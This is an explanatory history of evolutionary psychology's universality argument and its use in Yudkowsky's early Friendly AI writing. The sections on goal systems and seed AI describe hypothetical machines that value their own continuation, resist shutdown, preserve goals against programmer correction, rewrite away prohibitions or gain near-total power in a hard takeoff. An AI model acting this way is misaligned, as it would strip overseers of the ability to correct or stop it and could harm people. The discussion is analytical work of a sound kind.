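# Evolutionary psychology and the motives of machines in early Friendly AI thinking

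## Adaptations, goal systems and Friendly AI

Evolutionary psychology is the study of the human mind as a product of natural selection. Its practitioners ask what a fear, an appetite or a habit of reasoning did for the people who had it tens of thousands of years ago, and use the answer to work out how the mind is put together. Its best-known school grew up at the University of California, Santa Barbara, around the anthropologist John Tooby (1952–2023) and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Both took their doctorates at Harvard and were on the Santa Barbara faculty by 1991 (UC Santa Barbara, *Leda Cosmides*; UC Santa Barbara's notice of Tooby's death, 2023). They founded the Center for Evolutionary Psychology there in 1994, according to the centre's memorial page, *Remembering John Tooby* (2024).

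Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied some work in evolutionary psychology to the question of what a machine more intelligent than humans would want. Yudkowsky was mostly self-educated, according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and had been active among the Extropians, a group that hoped technology would help humans overcome their biological limits. In July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The founders expected machines to surpass human intelligence.

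Fiction portrays artificial minds as enemies plotting revolution, allies who may turn traitor, or comrades whose affection may not last. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky suggested tracing these stories from the words on the page to the social instincts of the people who wrote them, and from those instincts to the evolution that produced them. If he is right, the stories are rather poor evidence about machines, though good evidence about people. That leaves open what anyone can infer about a machine's motives from how human motives arose, and the rest of this history covers attempts to answer that question.

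### Genes, alleles and selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how a body develops or works, usually by specifying a protein. Many genes come in more than one version, called alleles. For example, babies digest the sugar in milk with an enzyme called lactase, but most mammals make little of it after weaning. About two in three human adults also make little lactase, and a large glass of milk may give them stomach ache. The others carry an allele that keeps lactase production going for life. (Strictly, the difference lies in a stretch of DNA beside the lactase gene that controls it, but it passes from parent to child just as an allele of the gene would.) Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and a single copy of the lifelong version is enough.

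An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of a gene in a population. A village of 100 people has 200 copies of the gene, so if 60 of those copies are the lifelong version, its frequency is 30%. Evolution, in its simplest sense, is change in allele frequencies.

Inherited variants often become more or less common because of selection pressure, some feature of the environment that makes one variant leave more descendants than another. Among people who kept herds, for instance, adults who could digest milk probably raised more children in bad years than adults who couldn't. The feature has to be there reliably. Edward Hagen's *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ* (2004) gives the example of a plant-eating animal whose food contains a poison that damages sperm. Not every animal has to swallow the poison, as long as those able to neutralise it do better on average than the rest over many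 generations.

Small advantages compound over generations. Suppose each copy of the lifelong allele leaves 5% more copies of itself in the next generation than the ordinary allele does. The ratio between the two then grows by a factor of 1.05 every generation. An allele that starts as one copy in a thousand will make up 99% of all copies after about 236 generations, or less than 5,000 years if a generation takes twenty years. This toy model ignores the fact that genes work in pairs, as well as the role of luck, which wipes out many useful alleles while they are still rare. Hagen gives a much longer time for useful mutations to arise and spread, 1,000 to 10,000 generations, or 20,000 to 200,000 years for humans. That is why evolutionary psychologists look to hunter-gatherers for the origins of the mind and have little interest in the last few thousand years of farms and cities. A change in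 the supply of one enzyme can spread quickly, but nobody in the field thinks a new emotion could.

Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes through recombination. When a parent makes an egg or sperm cell, that parent's two sets of chromosomes swap segments, and the child receives one mixed set from each parent. A woman with one copy of the milk allele and one copy of an allele for red hair may pass on both, one or neither. The milk allele still works after this reshuffling because it doesn't depend on which other alleles accompany it. But recombination can separate the alleles of a mechanism that needs a great many particular ones together. For this reason, Tooby and Cosmides argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that complex mental machinery must be nearly the same in everyone.

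### Adaptations, by-products and noise

Only some of an organism's traits exist because they were useful. In their 1990 paper, Tooby and Cosmides defined an adaptation as a trait that develops according to genetic instructions. Those instructions must have become established in the population because the trait, interacting with stable features of the environment, helped the individuals who had it, or their relatives, to reproduce.

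Relatives belong in the definition because they carry many of the same alleles. Yudkowsky's glossary retells a story in which the biologist J.B.S. Haldane was asked whether he would risk drowning to save his brother. He said he wouldn't, but that he would for two brothers or eight cousins. A brother shares on average half of one's genome and a first cousin an eighth, so either group adds up to one whole genome. An allele that makes people look after their kin can therefore spread even when it puts them at a disadvantage, which begins to explain how natural selection could produce a motive that isn't selfish in the ordinary sense.

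Not every trait is an adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of bone, which selection favoured for its rigidity and which also happens to be white. No ancestor left more children by having a white skeleton, so the colour is a by-product, meaning a property tied to an adaptation that did not itself help spread the genes for that adaptation. Other traits are random noise. Mutations, accidents of development and unusual circumstances all create small differences within a population. Occasionally a useless mutation spreads by chance until every member of the species has it, so a trait can be universal and still have no function.

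The test for whether a trait is an adaptation, which Tooby and Cosmides (2015) credit to a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams, is evidence of design: a fit between a trait and a problem so improbable that chance won't explain it. Eyes pass this test easily. In *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain* (2000), Tooby and Cosmides argued that random changes do not assemble a visual system any more than wind in a junkyard assembles aeroplanes. They concluded that all complex functional organisation in living things comes from selection, but in 2015 they made exceptions for supernatural events and artificial intervention. Biologists can usually ignore the second exception, but it matters when reasoning about AI, because an AI is entirely artificial.

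An adaptation need not be good for us, or have evolved for its current use. People value playing the piano, but the ability is a side effect of capacities that evolved for other things, much as a hair-dryer can also dry fruit. In biology, a trait's function is the effect that helped its genes spread in ancestral conditions, regardless of happiness, health or morality. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a baby who cries when her parents leave her alone in the dark. A baby in the suburbs is in no danger from hyenas, but she cries because babies left alone at night stood a fair chance of being eaten where the species evolved.

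Hagen similarly predicts that adults have an inborn aversion to snakes and spiders but not to cars, although cars now kill far more people. Particular hypotheses like these are more debatable than the general theory, as Hagen readily admits. Whatever the details, the baby is a good illustration of the difference between a motive's function and its content. The function of the crying is to keep predators away, but the baby wants her parents and has no beliefs about predators.

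### Goal systems

Yudkowsky described what a mind wants in terms closer to engineering than to biology. A goal system is the part of a mind that ranks outcomes and so guides its choices. The mind has a picture of how the world is and how it should be, predicts the result of each available action, and picks the action whose predicted result is closest to the desired one.

An example adapted from *Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the difference between subgoals and supergoals. A woman opens her car door to get in, gets in to drive to the office, drives there to do her job, and does her job for the money. These are all subgoals, because she wants each one only for what she expects it to lead to. She wants the money for her children, and she wants them to do well for its own sake, which makes their doing well a supergoal. If she loses her keys, opening the car door is no longer worth anything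 to her and she takes the train instead, but her concern for her children stays the same.

In the simplest version of such a system, a subgoal's desirability is the desirability of what it leads to, multiplied by the probability that it will lead there. In Yudkowsky's example, an event with an 83% chance of leading to an action worth 14.81 is itself worth 12.29. The event becomes less valuable if that chance falls, and worthless if the action no longer serves a purpose. A machine with unlimited computing power could do without subgoals and judge every action by its predicted effect on the supergoals, but real machines need the shortcuts. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not follow every line of play to the end, so it counted pieces and assessed positions. Even so, a queen had value only as a means of winning.

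Yudkowsky said that human beings don't fit this scheme very well. Depending on how one looks at a person, their supergoals might be their professed principles, their emotions, or pleasure and pain. He described this as a "godawful mess." The clean separation of supergoals from subgoals was therefore a proposal for how to design a mind, and in 2001 nobody had a generally intelligent machine to test it on.

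Even as an idealisation, though, it clarifies the question about motives. Many things that people seem to want for their own sake, such as food, company or the safety of their children, mattered in evolution only because they led to more descendants. A prediction that an AI will want to survive could likewise be about a supergoal or a subgoal. A supergoal would need some explanation of how it got there, while a subgoal needs only a machine that can predict that it will achieve little once switched off. The two could produce identical behaviour for years, until being switched off would serve the machine's other goals better.

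### Seed AI and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, meaning an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code. Yudkowsky coined the term, according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*. Such an AI might start with very modest abilities, but each round of improvement would make it better at making the next, until it surpassed human intelligence. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program made up of rules of thumb, some of which could alter other rules, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the alterations produced rules that crashed, and Eurisko discarded those and kept running. Yudkowsky considered it a first attempt at a seed AI in a sense, but acknowledged that it had no general intelligence.

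*Creating Friendly AI* recommends planning for a "hard takeoff", in which a seed AI goes from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or even hours and soon commands technology that gives it almost complete physical power over the world. The recommendation rests partly on engineering caution. Someone cautiously forecasting a new bridge's toll revenue halves the expected traffic, but the engineer who has to keep the bridge standing assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, an AI that stays safe with enormous power will probably stay safe when it is only running traffic lights. Yudkowsky also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely course of events, a forecast that the argument from caution doesn't support.

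Yudkowsky called the remedy "Friendly AI", with a capital F. The term covered the effort to make sure that an AI able to form plans in the real world would benefit humans and not harm them, however far it advanced beyond that point. It also referred to a machine built on those lines. "Friendly" described how the machine would act, and Yudkowsky stressed that it did not imply that the machine would feel warmly towards anyone or that its builders would copy the human instincts for friendship. As a rough summary of what Friendly behaviour would aim at, Yudkowsky offered "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" is important because the working assumption was that a Friendly AI would mostly defer to what individuals wanted for themselves.

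On this view, listing the right actions was the lesser part of building a Friendly AI. The AI would also have to be able to learn what is right where its programmers had got it wrong, and it would have to want to. Yudkowsky thought the desire to learn this was the part specific to Friendly AI, because any capable AI would need to be good at learning.

Friendly AI relies on what the machine wants rather than on forbidding it to do harm, because a seed AI can rewrite itself and so can rewrite a prohibition. Yudkowsky answered people who worried about this by pointing to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but never did, because he cared about people and could see that they would suffer for it. Likewise, a machine with Friendly supergoals would predict the harm that would follow from dropping them, and so would keep them.

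But this reasoning works equally well for a machine with bad supergoals, or with good ones slightly misstated. It too would predict that changing its goals would make its current goals less likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky saw this and proposed that the machine should treat its supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, open to correction by its programmers, instead of as true by definition. But the designers must correctly build the machine to do this before it starts rewriting itself.

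## Why complex adaptations should be shared by a whole species, 1990 to 1992

Yudkowsky's view of what a machine would lack depended on a view of what every human being has, which he took from Tooby and Cosmides. Their 1990 article in the *Journal of Personality* addressed a different problem. Some psychologists in that field were looking for a human nature common to everyone, while others studied how people differ. Genetic evidence seemed to support those studying differences. Since the 1960s, molecular methods had shown that each person differs genetically from the next in tens of thousands of ways. If genes vary that much, it was unclear why the minds they help to build should follow a common plan.

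Tooby and Cosmides answered that the variation is real but barely changes the plan. They were defending the psychological unity of humankind, or "psychic unity" in the older phrase they used, which is the claim that all humans share the same complex mental machinery. Anthropologists had long believed something like it. Tooby and Cosmides argued that it should be true because of what sexual reproduction does to machinery with many parts.

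### Engines, organs and shuffled genes

A car engine works because each part has a predictable size and shape that the other parts fit. Changing the colour of the radiator hose has no effect on the engine, but a wider piston will stop it unless someone also widens the cylinder.

Tooby and Cosmides sorted the variation that such a system can have into four kinds. Superficial variation, like the colour of the hose, does not significantly affect how the system works. Limited functional variation is a small change in one or a few parts that makes the whole work slightly better or worse. Disruptive variation breaks the system. In radical but coordinated variation, whole sets of parts change together to produce a different design that also works, such as another model of car, another species, or the other sex. Random mutation almost never produces a new coordinated design, because many matching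 changes would have to occur by chance in one animal. Evolution therefore proceeds mostly by limited functional changes to a design that already works.

Biologists call an organ like the eye a complex functional adaptation because it has several interdependent parts and needs many genes to build. Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of the human female reproductive system. It includes a uterus, fallopian tubes, hormone receptors in the brain and a means of making milk, and requires thousands of genes acting together. Even bacteria rely on sets of more than fifty genes that must act together.

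If the genes for such a system differed from person to person, recombination would give a child some of the instructions for one design and some for another. In a 1992 chapter on the psychological foundations of culture, Tooby and Cosmides compared this to building an engine from a mixture of Honda and Toyota parts. The 1990 article uses a biological example. If the genes for female organs existed only in females, and those for male organs only in males, their children would be random intermediates, with some of what each sex requires but not enough to be either.

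Since people have working organs, Tooby and Cosmides concluded that the genes underlying complex adaptations must be almost identical in everyone. Genes can vary freely only where the variation doesn't affect how the parts fit together.

Human anatomy supports this argument. Virtually everyone has two lungs, one neck, a pancreas and ten fingers. No two stomachs are exactly the same size or shape, but they have the same tissues and the same connections to neighbouring organs. Their design begins to differ only at the level of particular enzymes. The 1992 chapter noted that any page of *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world.

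They saw no reason to think that evolution had worked differently on the mind. Early research in artificial intelligence had shown that even moving half a dozen blocks around takes an intricate program, so they expected mental mechanisms to have many interdependent steps as well. This part of the case is weaker, because nobody in 1990 could count the parts of a mechanism for jealousy the way an anatomist can count lungs. If a motive depended on only a few genes, recombination would not stop it from varying. How much of the mind consists of specialised mechanisms is a separate dispute.

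### Inherited but not heritable

Studies of twins and families often find that a trait such as aggressiveness is heritable. Tooby and Cosmides argued that heritability is, if anything, evidence against a trait being an evolved adaptation.

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a trait comes from differences in their genes. Having two legs has a genetic basis, but its heritability is zero because practically everyone is born with two. Selection depends on heritable differences, but it also removes them, because the better variant becomes more common until everyone has it. The longer and more strongly selection has acted on a trait, the less heritable variation there should be. Tooby and Cosmides were interested in traits that people inherit but that, like having two legs, are not heritable in this sense.

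They explained how aggressiveness could still be heritable by supposing that every human has the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but that small inherited differences make it easier to set off in some people than in others. Similarly, one person may be terrified of snakes and another not bothered by them because the fear mechanism they share needs less provocation in the first person.

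This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two kinds of finding, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can nearly always attribute a large difference between two people to the setting of a shared mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides did have a standard for telling the cases apart. An alternative design would consist of many traits that vary together and make sense together as a solution to some problem, whereas a different setting would only produce more or less of the same trait.

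### Parasites and the three houses

The argument so far explains how a species can tolerate genetic diversity without losing its common design, but not why there is so much diversity or why animals reproduce sexually. Cloning looks more sensible from an engineer's point of view, because a parent that has survived to reproduce evidently has genes that work together, and a clone inherits all of them.

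Tooby and Cosmides thought that parasites, including disease-causing microbes, were the answer to both questions. Tooby had worked on this hypothesis in the early 1980s, as had several other biologists. A microbe may go through nearly a million generations in the lifetime of one human host. In that time it can become very well adapted to the host's particular proteins, and therefore to those of anyone genetically identical. A parent who cloned herself would expose her children to microbes that had spent decades evolving to live in her. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of proteins, so the microbes have to adapt again.

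Mixing genes only helps if people carry different versions of them. Most microbes in a population will be adapted to the most common proteins, so people with rare ones have an advantage. This is an example of frequency-dependent selection, in which the value of a trait depends on how common it is. As a rare allele spreads, it loses its advantage and another rare allele gains one, so over time the population accumulates many different versions of its genes.

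Parasites therefore favour variety, while complex adaptations need uniformity. Tooby and Cosmides showed how a species might have both by imagining three tract houses with the same layout, one made of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the brick one, and ants that dig through the brick house's mortar can't live on wood or stone. To the people who live there, the three houses are identical. Likewise, a protein can vary enough between individuals to hinder a microbe while doing the same job in each body.

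The match is not always perfect, and Tooby and Cosmides thought this explained much of human individuality. Slight differences between proteins cause slight differences in almost everything the brain does, including tastes, reflexes, memory and how easily people get angry. They compared the result to a population of initially identical people who had each received 10,000 microscopic brain lesions in random places, along with a few larger ones. These differences should build up most where they matter least. People vary more in their taste in hats or their beliefs about gods than in their wish to keep breathing or to avoid pain. If that is right, humans are most alike in the motives that did most to keep our ancestors alive and reproducing.

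Tooby and Cosmides also cited figures showing that about 85% of human genetic variation is found among members of the same local group, 8% between tribes or nations within a "race", and only 7% between "races". They took this to favour the parasite hypothesis. People catch diseases from their neighbours, so being genetically unlike them is an advantage, and variants from outside the group should do well. But recent common ancestry and regular intermarriage between groups would also produce a pattern like this, so the figures are rather weak evidence for the parasite hypothesis.

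The main argument doesn't depend on parasites being the source of genetic diversity. Even if all the diversity came from mutation and chance, recombination would still break up any complex design whose genes varied from person to person. Critics accused evolutionary psychologists of using genes to explain differences between races and classes. Tooby and Cosmides addressed this political criticism in their 1992 chapter, arguing that selection keeps human beings the same in every complex respect.

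### The chance of a complete set

Tooby and Cosmides made the case in words, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a system needs *n* genes, that a share *p* of the population carries each of them, and that carrying one tells you nothing about whether someone carries the others. The share of people who have the whole set is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. ("Gene" here is shorthand for the particular allele that the system needs.)

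Yudkowsky used several versions of this calculation. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he imagined a simplified world with one gene each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene were present in 20% of people, one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) uses ten genes, each present in 50% of people, and *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) uses six, each present in 10%.

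A real eye takes far more genes than that. In 2007, replying to a question from the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed at least 100, or perhaps 1,000 including those for the supporting parts of the brain, and asked readers to imagine each gene at 99% frequency. The last two rows of the table show that calculation.

| Genes needed | Share of people carrying each | Share of people with the whole set |
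|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 6 | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | about 1 in 23,000 |

If an eye needed a thousand genes and 99% of people carried each one, almost everyone would be blind. For nine people in ten to see, about 99.99% of the population would have to carry each gene.

The few people who had all six genes would also rarely pass the full set on to a child. Suppose a woman has one copy of each gene, each of which is carried by 10% of people, and her partner has none of them. Each of their children has a one in two chance of getting any particular gene, and so a one in 64 chance of getting all six. Most such families would lose the system in one generation.

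The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that one copy of each gene is enough and that *p* is the share of people who carry at least one copy. That share is higher than the allele's frequency, which counts copies of the gene rather than people. In the village of 100 people where 30% of the copies of the lactase gene are the lifelong version, about 51 people would have at least one such copy if the copies were distributed at random. Yudkowsky's illustrations leave out this difference. Including it would change the numbers, but the numbers would still shrink rapidly as *n* grows. More importantly, the calculation treats the system as all or nothing, as though somebody with four of the five genes for an eye got no benefit.

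### Building an adaptation one gene at a time

In the standard account, the genes for eyes become common one after another. Gene A is useful by itself and spreads. Gene B is useful only to those who have A, so it can spread once A is common. A third gene that depends on both can then spread. If all the genes had to turn up together, the same numbers would imply that eyes could never have evolved.

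B's chance of spreading depends on how common A already is. If B gives an advantage *s* to people who also have A and does nothing for anyone else, its average advantage is about *ps*, where *p* is the share of people with A. In the example in Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), B gives a 5% advantage alongside A, but only 1% of the population has A, so B's average advantage is 0.05%. By a rule of thumb from the 1920s, a new mutation's chance of eventually spreading to the whole population is about twice its advantage, so B's chance is about one in a thousand.

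With A at 20%, B's average advantage is only 1%, and each new copy has a 2% chance of taking over, compared with 10% if everyone already had A. B would also spread more slowly. Another formula from the same post gives the time needed as 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For 10,000 people, that is about 1,840 generations with A at 20%, or 370 with A universal. At twenty years per generation, B would need about 37,000 years instead of 7,400, but human evolution had several times that long.

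Yudkowsky overstated the point in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* when he wrote that A must become "nearly universal" before there is substantial selection for B. A commenter, apparently Tim Tyler, who wrote an essay against the whole doctrine, correctly objected that B can spread when 20% of people have A, provided that B does not harm those without A. Yudkowsky himself had allowed in the 2007 comments that selection for B would be significant once half the population had A.

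The objection no longer holds when B depends on several genes instead of one. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage only to people who have five other genes, each carried by 20% of the population. Only one person in 3,125 has all five, so B's average advantage is 0.0016%. A population of 10,000 has 20,000 copies of each gene, so a useless mutation has one chance in 20,000 of spreading to everyone by luck. B's chance is about one in 15,000. This figure comes from a fuller formula that includes population size, because the rule of thumb is inaccurate for advantages this small. Whether B survives therefore depends almost entirely on accidents, such as which of its first few carriers have large families.

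B's average advantage rises steeply as the other genes become common. It is 0.16% when each of the five is at 50%, nearly a hundred times what it was at 20%, and 3% when each is at 90%. But the more genes B needs, the more common they all have to be. If it needed a hundred, each at 95%, its average advantage would be only 0.03%. The real support for Tooby and Cosmides's conclusion is that a gene can join a complicated system only when nearly everyone already has nearly all of it, although the latest additions may still be spreading.

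Later additions also help keep the earlier ones in place. Once B, C and D depend on A, a new version of A that would be better on its own may ruin the other three. Yudkowsky noted that some human genes that control embryonic development have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

This model leaves out a lot. It holds the share of people with A constant while B spreads, although A would become more valuable as B became more common, and the two might increase together. It also leaves out the tendency of genes that are close together on a chromosome to be inherited together. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the rule of thumb for a mutation's chances assumes a population of constant size and a gene that works in a single copy. The chances are worse in a shrinking population.

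The most important assumption is that B is useless alone. If it gave even a half-percent advantage to people with none of the other genes, it would have a 1% chance of spreading regardless of which other genes people had. Many parts of real organs are useful alone, as a patch of light-sensitive skin is without a lens. The model better describes the refinements that a mature organ acquires late, which do nothing without the rest of the organ.

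### Exceptions to the rule

In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that complex functional adaptations are "usually, and necessarily, universal" within a species, although "usually" allows exceptions that "necessarily" rules out. By 2008 he had dropped "usually" and was saying that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are necessarily universal, except for differences between the sexes. Tooby and Cosmides had been more careful. They wrote of relative uniformity, and spent much of their 1990 article on how a single species can contain several designs.

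The sexes are the obvious example. Men don't have a uterus, which is a complex adaptation, but they carry nearly all the genes for building one and pass them on to their daughters. In humans, a single gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch that determines whether an embryo uses those genes or the ones for male organs. The article identified it as the gene for a protein called H-Y antigen, but geneticists soon found that it is a different gene, SRY. The switch contains hardly any of the information needed to build either sex. In alligators, the temperature of the eggs acts as the switch, without a special gene.

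The whole species shares the instructions for building an organ, but not every member develops it. This matters for psychology because the environment, like a gene, can switch such instructions on. Diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, and the two may look and behave like different species. Tooby and Cosmides expected evolution to favour environmental switches over genetic ones in most cases, since a genetic switch commits an animal at conception to a way of life that may not suit the place where it is born.

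They suggested that humans have many such conditional strategies. A child who grows up among violent people might develop a lower threshold for aggression, because in ancestral times violence at home was a sign of violence to come. This would explain the finding that abused children are disproportionately aggressive as adults. Genes inherited from violent parents could also explain it, and the evidence available in 1990 could not settle the matter. But if even some of these proposals are correct, people with the same evolved machinery may come to want quite different things.

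A shared mechanism can even produce differences that look genetic. If everyone has an inborn tendency to be aggressive when aggression is likely to work, big and strong people will be aggressive more often, because it works more often for them. Size and strength run in families, so aggressiveness will too, without any genetic difference in the part of the mind that controls it. Tooby and Cosmides called this reactive heritability.

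Yudkowsky thought that two designs with a genetic switch between them, like the male and female designs, could not last within one sex. One design would presumably be better than the other, so its version of the switch would spread, and the other design would disappear before it had time to become complex. The male and female designs both persist because neither can drive out the other.

Frequency-dependent selection is another way for differences to persist within a species. If a species of moth comes in brown and green, and birds learn to look for the more common colour, the rarer colour survives better, so neither takes over. The same can be true of behaviour. A "hawk" that always presses its attack does well in a population of "doves", which back away from fights, but in a population of hawks it is in danger because its opponents attack too.

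Tyler also raised frequency-dependent selection against Yudkowsky, citing blood types and sickle-cell anaemia. Another reader replied that those are single genes, not complex adaptations. That is a fair comment on the examples, but a single gene can be enough to switch between two complex designs, as it is with the sexes. Tooby and Cosmides had accepted in 1990 that such switches might exist for human personality. Before believing in one, they wanted evidence that several traits varied together, that the combination made sense as a strategy, and that the strategy's benefit fell as more people adopted it. They knew of no personality trait that had passed all three tests.

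### The ruff

Supergenes are a more serious difficulty for the argument, which assumes that recombination will scatter the genes behind a complex trait. A supergene is a cluster of such genes that passes from parent to offspring as a block. McGrath (2023) explains in *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies* that supergenes often involve an inversion, a stretch of chromosome in which the genes run in the reverse of their usual order. An inverted stretch doesn't line up properly with a normal one, which suppresses recombination between them.

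That calculation assumes the genes are inherited independently. If ten independent genes are each carried by 10% of people, one person in ten billion has the whole set, but if the ten are always inherited together, one person in ten has it.

Tooby and Cosmides accepted in a footnote that a very small number of interacting genes might become temporarily linked, but said that there was no evidence of a hundred functional genes ever having joined into a supergene in humans, and that they didn't expect any. Their claim was reasonable for humans, but geneticists have since found something close to such a supergene in birds.

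The ruff is a wading bird whose males come in three forms. Independents, which make up 80–95% of males according to *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection* (2019), usually have dark ornamental plumage and fight for small courts on a shared display ground. Satellites have pale plumage and no territory, and they temporarily ally with Independents to court females. Faeders have no ornamental plumage or courtship displays, and they look so much like large females that nobody recognised them as a third kind of male until 2006, according to *Genetic mapping of the female mimic morph locus in the ruff* (2013).

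A male's form depends on which version he has of a single stretch of chromosome 11, which is 4.5 million DNA letters long and contains up to 125 genes, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* (2021). Independents have the ordinary version, while Satellites and Faeders each have one copy of their own inverted version. According to *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* (2022), the Faeder inversion is about 3.8 million years old, and the Satellite version arose about half a million years ago through a rare recombination between the Faeder and ordinary versions. Three kinds of male, with different bodies, hormones and ways of courting, have therefore coexisted in one species for hundreds of thousands of years, and two of them for millions. No law of population genetics rules this out, so "necessarily" is too strong.

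A chick with two inverted copies cannot survive, so when two carriers mate, they lose a quarter of their offspring on average. Females carry the inversions too. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (2022) reports that Faeder females in a captive flock laid fewer eggs, produced smaller ones and lost more of their young than Independent females did. The researchers inferred that Faeder males probably make up for this by breeding more successfully than average. A block of genes that cannot recombine should also accumulate harmful mutations, although the study that McGrath describes found surprisingly few of them in the ruff.

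The ruff is a stronger objection to the word "necessarily" than to the idea of a shared design. An Independent and a Faeder have the same eyes, wings and digestion, which depend on genes elsewhere in the genome that every ruff has. Up to 125 genes in the supergene are inherited together, but they may not all help to make a Faeder. Birds of both sexes with an inversion have less testosterone than Independents, and a higher ratio of androstenedione, a related hormone, to testosterone. A hormone can affect feathers, fighting and courtship together, so changes to a few genes in the supergene may account for much of the difference. If so, the supergene works largely as an elaborate switch that acts on machinery the whole species shares.

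Nobody has found a comparable supergene for human temperament. The closest human equivalent is the Y chromosome, most of which does not recombine, and it determines sex, the one difference that everybody already accepted as an exception. "Usually" was the better of Yudkowsky's two adverbs, and exceptions should be very rare for a human mental mechanism that really does need hundreds of genes.

The rule applies only to things that evolve by sexual reproduction. Evolution cannot add a part for the sake of another that doesn't exist yet, but a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, to use an example from *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. When a reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* asked whether the principle also applied to ideas, Yudkowsky replied that it applies neither to ideas nor to the things people make, because people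 can change many parts of a design at once. Recombination gives humans good reason to expect their own machinery in one another, but not in something an engineer has built.

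## Why human instincts would not appear in a machine unaided, 1996 to 2001

As a teenager, Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the right motives for itself. He later came to think that engineers would have to provide them.

### A machine that would find out what is right

In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list post he sent at 17, Yudkowsky announced two essays he had put on the web. One was about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than human ones arrive and the future becomes impossible to predict. It offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He had found the idea in a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, and in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he recalled knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he was still working out what technologies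 and resources it would take to reach the Singularity.

Hurrying to build such machines makes sense only if they will probably be good. In 2008 Yudkowsky published several accounts of why he had once thought they would be. According to *My Childhood Death Spiral*, people used to tell him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, and he thought they were in denial. He had worked out his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. It therefore seemed to him that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far more moral. By 1997, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could.

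He also had an argument that building one was the right thing to do even if life might have no meaning. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero and no action is better than any other. The expected advantage of one action over another is then

*p* × (its advantage if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

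The second term is always zero, so people should act as if life had meaning, however small *p* is. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to agree on what that meaning was, so finding it would take a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered the fear that the machine would wipe out humanity by arguing that either doing so would be right, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine couldn't be wrong.

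The algebra is fine, but it omits the possibility that killing everyone is wrong and the machine knows people think so but doesn't care. Yudkowsky later traced the omission to an assumption he hadn't noticed making, that any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it. He also saw that a case in which every outcome was worth 100 would drop out of the calculation just as one in which every outcome was worth zero did.

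Yudkowsky warned in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was no longer sure of the order of these events, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. But *Singularity Analysis*, a page he wrote at the time (Yudkowsky, 1998), supports the main point. In it he gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value, and expected it to go quiet if so. This didn't worry him, because it did not affect any decision about where to put one's effort. *Comparative AI disasters*, a February 1999 post that appears to be his, objected to giving an AI special initial goals, partly because they would make the design less elegant.

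In 2008, Yudkowsky judged that the goal system he designed in 1997 would have pointlessly wiped out the human species. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He changed his mind gradually. In 2001, by his own account, he was still recommending Friendly AI as a precaution and was unsure whether a superintelligence could really devote itself to something as worthless as paperclips. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes *Creating Friendly AI*, although he was still using its argument about evolved motives in 2008.

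### From evolved abilities to evolved motives

The other essay he announced in 1996 was about evolution. It proposed "Algernon's Law", the claim that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. (The name refers to *Flowers for Algernon*, a story in which an operation makes a mouse, and then a man, more intelligent.) If a simple change made people cleverer without any drawback, selection would probably have spread it long ago, so a simple improvement that people still lack must have a drawback.

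In 1998 Yudkowsky found his own law turned against him. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, doubted that an AI of human ability would quickly become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky conceded that evolution seemed to be on More's side, since nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, and AIs might get stuck at the same place. He replied that human intelligence doesn't wire its own brain, as a self-improving AI would, and that a bigger brain would cost our ancestors more in food than it was worth. (The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.)

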